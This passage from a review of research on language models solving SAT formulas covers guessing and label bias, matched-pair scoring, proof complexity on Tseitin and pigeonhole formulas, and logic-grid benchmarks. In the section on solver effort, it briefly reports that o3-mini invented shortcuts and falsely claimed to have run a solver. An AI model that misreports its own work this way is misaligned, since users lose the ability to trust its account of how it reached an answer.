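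The models' written reasoning partly supports this. R1 made forced assignments, noticed contradictions and went back to earlier decisions, whereas GPT-4o assigned values greedily and never backtracked. But R1 also sometimes made mistakes that a solver would not, such as giving up before exploring every branch, overlooking a clause, or continuing to use a value it had already withdrawn.

### Guessing as another explanation for the dip

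A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments and, near the threshold, about 43 clauses. A program that tried every assignment would need at most about 44,000 clause checks, which take a computer a tiny fraction of a second. The average formula in the pool has 7.2 variables, and every formula takes a solver little computation at any density. The hard region is named for the difficulty of much larger formulas.

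However, even in formulas this small, the chance of guessing a solution falls sharply as density rises. By the calculation used earlier for the threshold, a random assignment satisfies a formula with n variables and density α with probability (7/8)^(αn). The table gives this probability for ten variables.

| Density | Chance that a random assignment works | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
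| 1 | 26% | 269 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 71 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 19 |
| 4.26 | 0.34% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0.02 |

A simple procedure could try 30 random assignments, return one if it works, and otherwise answer that there is no solution. For a formula with the average number of solutions, it finds one about 88% of the time at a density of 2 but only about 10% of the time at 4.26. At a density of 8, at most about 2% of formulas are satisfiable, so the default answer is almost always right. The procedure therefore does well at low and high densities and badly on satisfiable formulas near the threshold, without any search. Its overall accuracy would dip less than the models' did, because "no solution" is also the right answer for some formulas near the threshold.

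Some models do seem to have used a default answer. Hazra and colleagues describe models that outlined a method for a long formula, said it was too complex to solve by hand, and then returned the answer for an unsatisfiable formula, which earns full marks at high densities.

The link with the satisfiability ratio also fits this explanation. Hazra and colleagues plotted accuracy against the ratio separately for the easy and hard regions, and most models did better at higher ratios in both. The number of solutions therefore mattered even among formulas from the same region. Some formulas in the hard region were also easy to solve by guessing. According to the 2024 paper, the highest ratio there was about 0.4, so a random guess would solve such a formula about 40% of the time. Ratios this high are possible because the pool includes formulas with only three variables, which have eight possible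 assignments, and each clause rules out exactly one of them.

The 2025 paper includes two controls that are easy for a solver at any size: 2-SAT and a form of Horn-SAT, in which no clause has more than one positive literal and unit propagation alone settles every formula. R1 was almost perfect on both. The other models showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT, but their accuracy on 2-SAT dipped near its threshold, at a density of 1. Hazra and colleagues interpret the dip as sensitivity to structural hardness. But 2-SAT never requires an exponential search, so the dip shows that a model's accuracy can fall near a threshold for reasons other than the need for such a search. About 16% of the formulas in each control pool are satisfiable, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score about 84% on either.

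Guessing explains R1's results much less well, since R1's accuracy did not depend on how many solutions a formula had. R1 also could not have written out a check of every assignment. Its limit of 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) leaves about 31 tokens for each of the 1,024 assignments, which is too few to check 43 clauses. R1 must have ruled out many assignments at once, as a backtracking search does. But its reasoning grew longer with density and stayed long where almost every formula is unsatisfiable, whereas solvers finish quickly there. Hazra and colleagues attribute this to R1 trying several strategies before it answered that there was no solution.

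Even a small search may be hard for a model that has to keep track of it in text, so the shortcut explanation could still be partly right. This is difficult to test because changing the density also changes the formula's length, its likely label and the chance of a lucky guess. Separating the effect of search from these other factors requires experiments that hold density nearly fixed.

### Accuracy that follows the labels

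Zhang and colleagues used formulas with 75 variables, which are far too large to solve by guessing an assignment. At a density of 3.5, a random assignment satisfies the formula less than once in a thousand trillion tries. Guessing whether a formula is satisfiable is easy, however, because practically every formula at that density is.

Researchers generated 320 formulas at each of five densities (3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5) and asked twelve models whether each formula was satisfiable and, if so, for a satisfying assignment. Most models answered "satisfiable" for almost every formula, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5 and close to zero at 5.0 and above. Because they gave the same answer throughout, their low accuracy on dense formulas doesn't show that they found those formulas extremely hard. MiniSat's effort peaks near a density of 4.26 and then falls, but most models'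 accuracy did not recover at higher densities.

GPT-5 and o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI, were the main exceptions. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as density rose, but this decline came later and was much more gradual than the actual fall in the share of satisfiable formulas. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model how many decisions and conflicts its solution had involved. The models' counts bore little relation to MiniSat's, so they are not a reliable measure of a formula's difficulty.

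A test can prevent this by including equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, but the average score can still hide a bias. In *SATBench*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned SAT formulas into 2,100 short stories with conditions, such as a story about musicians choosing which genres to perform. The best model, o4-mini, scored 89.4% overall. The table shows how several models did on the hardest stories, those with 31 to 50 conditions.

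| Model | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.4% | 19.6% | 52.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o's two scores add up to 100%. A model that ignored the conditions and randomly answered "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time would be expected to get the same scores. R1 and o4-mini have nearly equal averages but opposite weaknesses, so which is better depends on the kind of problem. R1's result also shows that not every model is biased towards "satisfiable".

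Wei and colleagues control difficulty through the number of clauses, which need not match the amount of search required. Their formulas average 35.8 variables but only 20.6 clauses, a density of about 0.6. A random 3-SAT formula that sparse would almost certainly be satisfiable. By a standard result, the smallest contradictory group of clauses in an unsatisfiable formula has more clauses than variables. If the formula has 36 variables and 21 clauses, at least 16 variables must therefore be absent from that group. The paper's own example of an unsatisfiable formula has four clauses, and unit propagation refutes it without any decisions. Such puzzles may test whether a model can find the relevant conditions in a long story more than whether it can search.

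A model can also give a correct verdict without giving a solution. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the models' explanations supported their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles, but gave both the right verdict and a valid assignment on only 46.1%. For o4-mini the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%. GPT-4o's judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 examples. Even with a fairly generous allowance for its mistakes, the verdicts alone overstated how well the models solved the puzzles.

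### Matched pairs and the Accurate Differentiation Rate

Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with an almost identical satisfiable one to remove the advantage of always giving the same answer. They started from unsatisfiable formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0. For each, they tried negating a literal, then replacing a literal with another variable, then deleting a clause, and stopped as soon as MiniSat found a solution. The two formulas in a pair have nearly the same length and density, so a model can't use either feature to tell which one is satisfiable.

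They scored the models by the *Accurate Differentiation Rate* (ADR), the share of pairs in which the model gets both verdicts right. For M pairs,

ADR = (1/M) · Σ AᵢBᵢ,

where Aᵢ is 1 if the model is right about the satisfiable member of pair i and 0 otherwise, and Bᵢ is the same for the unsatisfiable member.

Let r_S be the model's accuracy on the satisfiable members and r_U its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones. Then

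max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U) ≤ (r_S + r_U)/2.

The upper bound holds because a model cannot get both members of a pair right more often than it gets either one right. The ADR reaches the lower bound when the model's errors on the two members overlap as little as possible, so that the most pairs contain an error. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, for example, the ADR must lie between 50% and 70%. The last term is ordinary accuracy, which is never lower than the ADR. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and an ADR of zero.

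Random guessing, however, can score up to 25% on average. A model that answers "satisfiable" with probability q, whatever the formula, gets both members of a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1/2. An ADR below 25% is therefore no better than guessing, and one slightly above it is weak evidence of ability.

With 5 or 10 variables, the ADR was generally close to 1. At 25 variables, it was usually below 0.2 for the models not specially trained to reason, although their ordinary accuracy was still around 50%. GPT-5 scored 0.79 at that size, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, given 70 pairs.

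At 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about 20% of its runs finished before the time limit. The score must leave out the unfinished runs, since the ADR could not have been much above 0.20 if they had counted as errors. GPT-5 therefore gave two correct verdicts on at most about 7% of all the pairs at that size. The runs that finished were probably on easier formulas, in which case 0.35 is too high an estimate for the full set. But a timeout is partly a limit of the experiment, and GPT-5 might have solved more pairs with more time. The fall from 0.79 to 0.35 shows that GPT-5 had serious trouble with larger formulas, but not how much its reasoning got worse.

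The pairs are also unusual formulas. Suppose the two members differ in a single clause C, and call the remaining clauses R. Because R and C together are unsatisfiable, any assignment that satisfies R makes all three literals in C false. Every solution of the satisfiable member also satisfies R, so it gives those three variables the same values. A model that sets any of them differently cannot reach a solution. The satisfiable members are thus only just satisfiable, which makes them a demanding test but a poor sample of ordinary random formulas. Below the threshold, the unsatisfiable members are unusual too, because nearly all large random formulas there are satisfiable.

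Zhang and colleagues used 2-SAT pairs as a control. GPT-5 still had a very high ADR on these pairs at 50 variables, so it could follow a formula with that many variables when the logic was simpler. Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all 2-SAT pairs with more than ten variables, which suggests that search was not the only cause of its trouble with 3-SAT.

The translated problems were harder for GPT-5 than the original formulas. When Zhang and colleagues converted the 25-variable pairs into vertex cover problems, GPT-5's ADR dropped from 0.79 to about 0.27, barely above chance. The textbook translation turns a 25-variable formula with 94 clauses into a graph with 332 vertices, so the model has much more to keep track of even though the answer is the same. GPT-5 did better on a separate set of graph-colouring pairs, with an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60.

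### Solver effort as a difficulty scale

For the decision and search tasks in *SATQuest*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a formula's difficulty by the number of decisions the solver Glucose needed, instead of by density. Their test set has 140 pairs, each with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula of nearly identical structure. It has ten pairs for each size from 3 to 16 variables, all with four clauses per variable. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model gets credit on the decision task only if it is right about both formulas in a pair.

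Accuracy generally fell as the number of solver decisions rose, though the decline was more gradual for the strongest models. This is better evidence of a link between solver effort and model failure than a dip in accuracy near 4.26, but it is far from conclusive. Density is fixed in this set, so the number of decisions tends to rise with the number of variables, and formulas with more variables are also longer and harder to guess. Isolating the effect of search would require comparing formulas of the same size that take the solver different amounts of work.

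The models wrote more as the formulas became harder. But on the most difficult tasks, which asked for a smallest contradictory group of clauses or a smallest set of clauses to remove, o3-mini's answers became shorter again. Zhao and colleagues found that it had begun to invent shortcuts or falsely claim to have run a solver, so a short answer is not a reliable sign of an easy problem.

They also presented the same formulas in four ways: in ordinary mathematical notation, in DIMACS (the plain numerical format that solvers read), and as two different stories about friends choosing cookies. One of the stories stated each condition in terms of what would make a friend unhappy. The table shows how often three reasoning models found a valid assignment for the satisfiable formulas.

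| Model | Mathematical notation | DIMACS | Story | Story with negated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86% | 87% | 90% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 75% | 39% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76% | 67% | 57% | 61% |

A solver needs the same effort for all four versions once they are translated into its input format. But QwQ-32B solved fewer than half as many formulas in story form as in mathematical notation, so at least for this model, wording had an effect that counting solver decisions could not predict. On mathematical notation alone, QwQ-32B looks about as capable as o3-mini.

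Zhao and colleagues then tested whether training a model on small formulas would improve its accuracy on larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that initially solved 18% of the search problems in mathematical notation, on formulas with 3 to 8 variables. The model received a reward whenever a program confirmed that its answer was correct. Its accuracy improved on the test set, which includes formulas with up to 16 variables, and Zhao and colleagues report that it also improved on formulas larger than those in training. An average over the whole test set doesn't isolate the gains on larger formulas, because six of the set's 14 sizes also appear in the training data.

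The improvement carried over to larger formulas but hardly to other ways of writing them. After training on mathematical notation, the model did only slightly better on stories or even on DIMACS. Training on the harder task of satisfying as many clauses as possible also improved the search for complete solutions, but the reverse was not true. Work on such training continues in *SAT-RL* (2026), which uses symbolic solvers to train models in logical reasoning.

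### Results for newer models, with and without tools

*SATQuest* appeared in July 2026, but the models it tested date from April 2025 or earlier. Two other 2026 papers include newer models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, February 2026) tested seven open models on constructed 2-SAT formulas. In one family, a chain of implications leads from a literal to its negation and back again, which makes the formula unsatisfiable. Qwen3-Next-80B identified every such formula with 5 clauses as unsatisfiable, but only 76.7% of those with 100. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model fell from 98.3% to 51.7% over the same range. Solving 2-SAT does not require exponential search, so these failures must have another cause, possibly the need to keep track of a long chain.

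The same tests included satisfiable formulas, for which the models had to supply an assignment. In one family with ten clauses, all seven models gave the right verdict every time, but Llama-3.3-70B gave a valid assignment in only 1.7% of cases, compared with 80% to 93.3% for the other six. Llama-3.3-70B also recognised no more than 20% of the unsatisfiable chains at any length, so its verdicts on satisfiable formulas were probably perfect because it tends to answer "satisfiable".

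*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on SAT and eight other kinds of puzzle. The models had to give complete solutions, which a program checked. Across the nine tasks, accuracy was high on simple problems but dropped rapidly, often by more than 50%, beyond a level of complexity that differed from task to task. Gains in one family of puzzles did not carry over to others, so success on another puzzle would be weak evidence of ability on SAT.

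Utsho and colleagues describe the decline as a collapse and place its threshold where accuracy falls most steeply. Every declining curve has a steepest point, even a gradual one, so finding such a threshold does not show that the failure is sudden. They also treat sudden failure as a sign of pattern matching and gradual failure as a sign of real reasoning, which seems too simple. A model that follows a correct procedure but occasionally makes a mistake will also fail quite suddenly if the number of steps grows fast enough.

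These scores are for models working without a solver. In the 2024 and 2025 papers, Hazra and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo translate the menu puzzles into formulas, which they passed to MiniSat. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density, including the region where the same model had scored about 10% on its own. The translation was easy because the puzzles followed a fixed template that a simple program could also have converted. If the puzzles were worded more freely, the model might misstate a condition, and the solver would then solve the wrong problem.

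## Formulas of equal density but unequal proof length

On random formulas, solver effort varies with density, so the dip in accuracy that Hazra and colleagues found near the threshold cannot show whether models fail on the problems that take a solver the most work. Testing this requires formulas that have the same density and label but take very different amounts of work to solve.

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, offers such formulas. The shortest proof that a formula is unsatisfiable grows slowly with the formula's size in some families and exponentially in others of nearly the same density. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, gave language models formulas of both kinds and found that how hard a formula was for the solver did not predict how hard it was for the models.

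### Resolution refutations

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which derives (C ∨ D) from the clauses (C ∨ x) and (D ∨ ¬x). The rule is sound because C must hold if x is false, and D must hold if x is true. A *refutation* applies the rule until it reaches the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The length of a refutation is the number of clauses it contains. Every unsatisfiable formula has a refutation, but some have no short one.

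Proof length matters because conflict-driven solvers in effect build resolution proofs. Nordström (2015) explains in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* that every clause such a solver learns follows by resolution from clauses it already has. A run that ends in "unsatisfiable" therefore contains a resolution refutation. If the shortest refutation is enormous, no choice of guesses will make the solver fast, unless a preprocessing step uses another kind of reasoning.

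A solver may run into many conflicts on a formula that has a short refutation, because it may fail to find that refutation. Nordström describes some highly regular formulas about counting that have short refutations but are extremely hard for solvers in practice, even at small sizes. The same solver handles them very quickly when it makes its guesses in a different order. The number of conflicts is therefore only a rough guide to proof length.

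### Parity constraints on a graph

The logician G. S. Tseitin introduced the most useful family for this purpose in the 1960s. A Tseitin formula starts from a graph whose nodes are labeled 0 or 1. Each edge is a variable, and the formula requires the number of true edges at each node to be odd if the node's label is 1 and even if it is 0. When the labels add up to an odd number, the formula is unsatisfiable, because adding up the true edges node by node counts each one twice, once at each end, and so always gives an even total.

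The smallest example is a triangle. Edge x joins nodes A and B, edge y joins A and C, and edge z joins B and C. Node A has label 1 and the others have label 0, which gives these clauses:

- A (exactly one of x and y is true): (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)
- B (x and z are equal): (x ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ z)
- C (y and z are equal): (y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬y ∨ z)

If x equals z and y equals z, then x equals y, which contradicts the constraint at A. Resolution reaches the same conclusion in five steps.

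| Step | Clauses used | New clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x ∨ y), (¬x ∨ z) | (y ∨ z) |
| 2 | (y ∨ z), (¬y ∨ z) | z |
| 3 | (¬x ∨ ¬y), (x ∨ ¬z) | (¬y ∨ ¬z) |
| 4 | (¬y ∨ ¬z), (y ∨ ¬z) | ¬z |
| 5 | z, ¬z | empty clause |

On larger graphs, the length of the refutation depends on the shape of the graph. Combining the constraints of a group of nodes cancels the edges inside the group and leaves one parity constraint on the edges leaving it. In resolution, a parity constraint must be written as clauses. A constraint on k edges needs 2^(k−1) clauses of k literals each, so a group with 20 outgoing edges would need more than half a million clauses.

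A ladder graph has two long rails joined by rungs. A proof can process its nodes one at a time from left to right, with at most three edges connecting the processed nodes to the rest. Each intermediate constraint then needs at most four clauses, so the refutation grows only in proportion to the length of the ladder.

An *expander* is a graph in which every group of up to half the nodes has many edges leading out of it. A proof that takes in the nodes one by one, in any order, must at some stage cover about half the graph, and a very large number of edges lead out of that half. This is only the intuition, since a refutation doesn't have to work through the nodes this way. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that all resolution refutations of Tseitin formulas on expanders are exponentially long. A large random graph with three edges at every node is almost certainly an expander.

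A graph's *treewidth* measures how far it is from being a tree. It is 1 for a tree and 2 for a ladder. *Characterizing Tseitin-formulas with short regular resolution refutations* (2021) covers graphs with a bounded number of edges at each node and regular resolution, a restricted form of resolution. For Tseitin formulas on these graphs, the shortest regular resolution refutations have polynomial length exactly when the treewidth grows no faster than the logarithm of the graph's size.

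These results concern hardness for resolution, not for every method. *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) notes that other proof systems refute Tseitin formulas easily even when the treewidth is high. A person or language model that spots the parity argument only needs to add up the labels.

Pigeonhole formulas, with one more pigeon than holes, are another standard hard case. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that their resolution refutations are exponentially long. Counting the pigeons and holes immediately shows that the formulas are unsatisfiable, but resolution has no efficient way to count.

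### Expanders and ladders of nearly equal density

Verma generated unsatisfiable Tseitin formulas on random graphs with three edges at every node, which are probably expanders, and on ladders. No clause in either family has more than three literals. An expander formula on 12 nodes has 18 variables and 48 clauses, a density of 2.67, while a ladder formula on 12 nodes has 16 variables and 40 clauses, a density of 2.5. The densities differ slightly because the ladder's four corner nodes have only two edges each, which is also why eight of its clauses have two literals instead of three.

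The comparison also included pigeonhole formulas, unsatisfiable random formulas with a density of about 6, and satisfiable random formulas with a density of about 3. The table shows the median number of conflicts that the solver Glucose needed for three of the unsatisfiable families.

| Variables (approx.) | Expander | Ladder | Dense random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28.5 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 68.5 | 20 | 7.5 |
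| 24 | 113 | 33 | 11 |
| 36 | 550 | 59 | 16.5 |
| 48 | 2,551 | 84 | 25.5 |
| 60 | 5,550 | 117 | 43.5 |

At about 60 variables, Glucose needed on average 51 times as many conflicts to solve the expander formulas as the ladder formulas. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers from 36 variables upwards, by a factor that ranged at the largest size from 32 for MergeSat to 227 for MiniSat. The dense random formulas were the easiest of the unsatisfiable families for Glucose, even though they were more than twice as dense as the expanders.

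### The models' verdicts

Verma then tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 on 243 formulas each. Sixty came from each large family, and three were pigeonhole formulas. The models received the formulas in DIMACS format and had to say only whether each was satisfiable. An answer without a clear verdict counted as wrong. The gaps in the last row were calculated from unrounded figures.

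| Family | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Dense random, unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

If the formulas that are hard for Glucose were also hard for the models, all the models should have done better on ladders. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did, but Llama 4 did much worse. The pooled gap of +1.7 points could easily be chance (p = 0.74), but it averages effects in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean that the shape of the graph made no difference. The shape clearly affected Llama 4's results, in the opposite direction to what solver effort would predict.

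Across all unsatisfiable formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right when Glucose needed more conflicts (a correlation of +0.15). Much of this correlation probably comes from the dense random formulas, on which every model did worst or nearly worst. These formulas are also longer. At 24 variables, a dense random formula has about 144 clauses and an expander formula has 64.

Every formula in these families is unsatisfiable, so accuracy on a family is how often the model answers "unsatisfiable". Llama 4 was right about every satisfiable random formula and wrong about every dense unsatisfiable one, so it must have answered "satisfiable" for practically all 120 random formulas. Its score of zero on the dense ones therefore reflects a default answer and is little evidence of how hard they were for it. The gap between ladders and expanders may likewise depend more on which formulas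 look unsatisfiable to a model than on which ones it can refute.

A matched control could separate the two. Changing the label of one node makes an unsatisfiable Tseitin formula on a connected graph satisfiable and alters only the negation signs in that node's clauses. Such pairs would allow the kind of paired scoring that Zhang and colleagues used. Verma's satisfiable controls were random formulas, which look quite different from Tseitin formulas, so they cannot show whether a model distinguishes satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas on the same graph.

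The size of the formulas weakens the result further. The models were tested only on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy approaches a floor on larger ones. At 12 to 24 variables, Glucose needed only about three and a half times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. The fifty-fold gap appears at sizes where the models' verdicts were no longer informative. A modest difference in solver effort might affect accuracy only slightly, and the other differences between the two graphs could easily hide that effect.

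Those other differences are visible in the text. A model could detect the ladder's two-literal clauses or its regular pattern of connections without doing any search. Verma acknowledges this and doesn't claim to have isolated proof length from every other feature of the graph.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. The three in the main analysis come from two model families, and none is a reasoning model. Verma excluded a fourth, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, because it gave no verdict on 78% of the formulas, though including it would have changed the pooled gap only to +2.5 points. Verma kept Mistral Large 3, which gave no verdict on 29% of the formulas. It gave none on 58% of the satisfiable formulas, which accounts for most of its poor score on them.

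The experiment shows that formulas that take a solver more effort need not be harder for models. Using conflicts to measure difficulty for models therefore requires evidence that the two are related for the models and formulas being tested. The experiment does not rule out that search is sometimes the obstacle, especially for models that can search. Sudoku offers another test, with solver backtracks as a similar measure.

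### Renaming variables and reordering clauses

Verma also changed the appearance of formulas without changing their logic. For each of five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes, he made 15 versions by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. Every refutation of the original becomes an equally long refutation of the new version, so based on proof complexity, the new version should be as hard as the original.

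Llama 3.3 correctly called all five formulas unsatisfiable in their standard form, including the one with seven holes, which takes Glucose about 7,100 conflicts to solve. Its accuracy averaged 6.7% on the altered versions and fell by at least 86 points for every formula. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and 6.7% of the altered ones, all of them versions of the smallest formula.

A further test gives only weak support to the obvious explanation for Llama 3.3's results, that it recognises the textbook layout of a pigeonhole formula. Llama 3.3 wrongly classified 19% of satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole formulas as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. If it relied on the resemblance alone, its error rate on the lookalike formulas should have been far higher. Llama 4 showed almost no such effect.

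Five base formulas are a small sample, and other models seem much less sensitive to names. *INDUCTION* (2026), a benchmark in which models must find a logical formula that defines a concept, includes a trial of 30 tasks with every symbol consistently renamed. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 33.3% and GPT-5.2's rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a change of two tasks each. The trial didn't shuffle anything, so it didn't test whether order matters.

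Es-sebbani and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 2-SAT formulas with the clauses in their original order and in a random one. Shuffling the clauses changed accuracy significantly in every family of formulas and raised it in one. Their explanation is that related clauses placed side by side can lead a model to settle on the wrong structure too early. Switching between six fixed sentence patterns made little difference, but accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model retold each clause as a piece of a detective, spy or heist story.

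Shuffling can also change a solver's running time enormously, as Gent and Walsh found with the formula that took a week. But a complete solver that finishes gives the same answer on every version, whereas Llama 3.3's answers varied between versions.

### Tokens spent on easy and hard formulas

Verma counted the tokens in each answer and found no consistent sign that the three models above wrote more when formulas were harder, which a model could do even if its verdicts were poor. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of 555 tokens for expanders and 557 for ladders. Llama 4 wrote less for expanders (about 1,220 tokens, against 1,390 for ladders), and Mistral Large 3 showed no clear difference.

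The reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote much longer answers. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, its median length was 8,385 tokens for expanders and 9,998 for ladders, the reverse of their order by solver effort. Within the expander family, it wrote more for formulas that took Glucose more conflicts to solve, but this relationship disappeared once Verma controlled for formula length.

With larger formulas and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the order reversed, with 19,976 tokens for expanders and 17,889 for ladders. There were only 24 usable answers for each family, so this difference could be chance (p = 0.17), but a moderate effect could also have gone undetected. The expander formulas in this test took Glucose between 183 and 11,579 conflicts, a range of solver effort that the accuracy test never reached.

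Nemotron used the most tokens on the family that was easiest for Glucose. With the smaller limit, it used its whole token budget on all 28 dense random formulas for which it gave a verdict, and its accuracy on the family was under 4%. It was right about every satisfiable control. A long answer is therefore a poor sign that a formula is hard for a solver, though it may well be a sign that the formula is hard for Nemotron. Verma did not test how accuracy on each formula would change with a larger or smaller budget, so it is unclear whether the extra tokens were wasted.

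### Tseitin families with equal numbers of clauses

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, come closer to the view that proof complexity matters for models. They compared Tseitin formulas that had the same number of clauses but were built on graphs of different structure, and found that the families could differ substantially in difficulty for language models. They also found that overall accuracy often hid a strong bias towards one label.

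This is good evidence that the number of clauses is an inadequate measure of difficulty. It is weaker evidence that proof length is the cause, because, as Verma points out, the families also differed in number of variables, text length and clause width. The two papers are compatible, since Verma's models also responded to the structure of the graph, though not in a consistent direction. Jiang and Cai leave it to later work to test whether solver effort predicts failures on individual formulas, which is closer to what Verma did.

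### Sharp differences on easy 2-SAT formulas

Solver effort cannot explain differences between formulas that are all easy to solve. Es-sebbani and colleagues built several families of satisfiable 2-SAT formulas. In the *equivalence* family, each pair of clauses makes one variable equal to another or to its opposite. In the *backbone* family, some pairs of clauses force a variable to one value, and the remaining clauses are easy to satisfy. In the *bridge* family, a single clause connects a group of variables biased toward true with a group biased toward false. The table shows how often four of the seven models gave a valid assignment for formulas with 50 clauses.

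| Model | Equivalence | Bridge | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 13.3% | 71.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.7% | 58.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8.3% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.3% | 83.3% | 98.3% |

The other three models also did far better on the backbone family than on the equivalence family. Yet a solver using unit propagation never reaches a conflict on an equivalence formula, because any value it guesses for one variable sets the linked variables without contradiction. On a backbone formula, a wrong guess for a forced variable causes a conflict. Counting conflicts would therefore put the two families in the wrong order of difficulty for all seven models, though the counts are tiny for both.

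Structure also affected difficulty within a family. With the number of clauses held at about 20, equivalence formulas became harder for models as the share of freely chosen variables rose. Each of these formulas has ten variables whose values depend on the free ones, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 1/1,024 however many free variables there are. A lower chance of guessing correctly therefore cannot explain the added difficulty. In the bridge family, formulas were hardest when the two groups were about equal in size. When one group was much larger, a model could come close to a solution by giving nearly every variable the same value.

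For models, a formula made of 50 clauses and a copy with the variables renamed was about as hard as one with 100 different clauses, even though solving the first half solves the second. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that adding irrelevant clauses to a fixed core made all three satisfiable families harder.

In a conference presentation, Es-sebbani and colleagues argue that failures on 2-SAT reveal a gap in reasoning, not search. Some failures, however, may come from long answers being cut off. Phi-4-reasoning-plus ran out of tokens on 30.5% of its answers, and these counted as wrong. For the four models in the table, the rate was at most 3.6%, so truncation explains little of the gap between families. The results show that a formula can be hard for a model without being hard for a solver, but they don't show whether formulas that are hard for solvers are usually hard for models too.

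### Proofs instead of verdicts

The best evidence for some overlap comes from a test that requires proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave models 300 problems in propositional logic, each with premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Every step of a proof had to follow from at most five earlier formulas, and a program checked each step, so a model could not earn credit by guessing a label.

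Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the conclusions and GPT-5.2 proved 53%, but success varied greatly between families. Most of the leading models did very well on long chains of implications. Tseitin and pigeonhole-style problems were much harder, and no model reached 40% on *subset cardinality* problems. In these, a graph has two sides, and at least half of the edges at each left node must be true, while at most half at each right node can be. The contradiction comes from counting edges over the whole graph and can't be found in any small group of constraints. Problems in the harder families were no larger than the rest, and some easier families had larger ones.

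Resolution is also weak on counting and parity problems, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that language models share this weakness. That seems plausible for each family as a whole. However, their test included only problems with a resolution proof of fewer than 300 steps, so exponentially long proofs cannot explain the models' failures. The families also differ in many ways besides how hard they are for resolution. Resolution and the models may be weak at the same kinds of argument, in which case a solver's effort on a particular formula would still be a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model.

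Models sometimes discover that argument. In more than a dozen of the 70 graph-colouring problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the abstract formulas described a graph and reasoned about its colours directly. This strengthens the concern that a model may react to the visible structure of Verma's graphs. It also means the shortest resolution proof is not a lower limit on the work a model has to do.

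Many failed proofs contained elementary mistakes, such as concluding A from "A or B". Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected the proofs with logical errors from nine leading models, took one faulty step from each, and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid. The models rejected every faulty step. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in avoiding mistakes throughout a long proof, which a count of solver conflicts does not measure.

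## Logic-grid puzzles graded by solver conflicts

In Verma's experiment, the models tended to default to one verdict, which made it hard to tell which formulas were difficult for them. Logic-grid puzzles avoid this problem because the model has to fill in a whole grid. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,000 such puzzles, graded by the size of the search space and by the number of conflicts a solver meets. The paper reports accuracy separately for four tiers of difficulty, so anyone can recalculate a model's score for a different mix of puzzles.

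### A puzzle with three houses

A logic-grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, describes a row of houses with several attributes, such as the occupant's name and favourite drink. Each attribute has as many values as there are houses, and no two houses share a value. An example from Lin and colleagues has three houses and three attributes: name (Eric, Peter, Arnold), drink (milk, water, tea) and hobby (photography, cooking, gardening). In slightly shortened form, the clues are:

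1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
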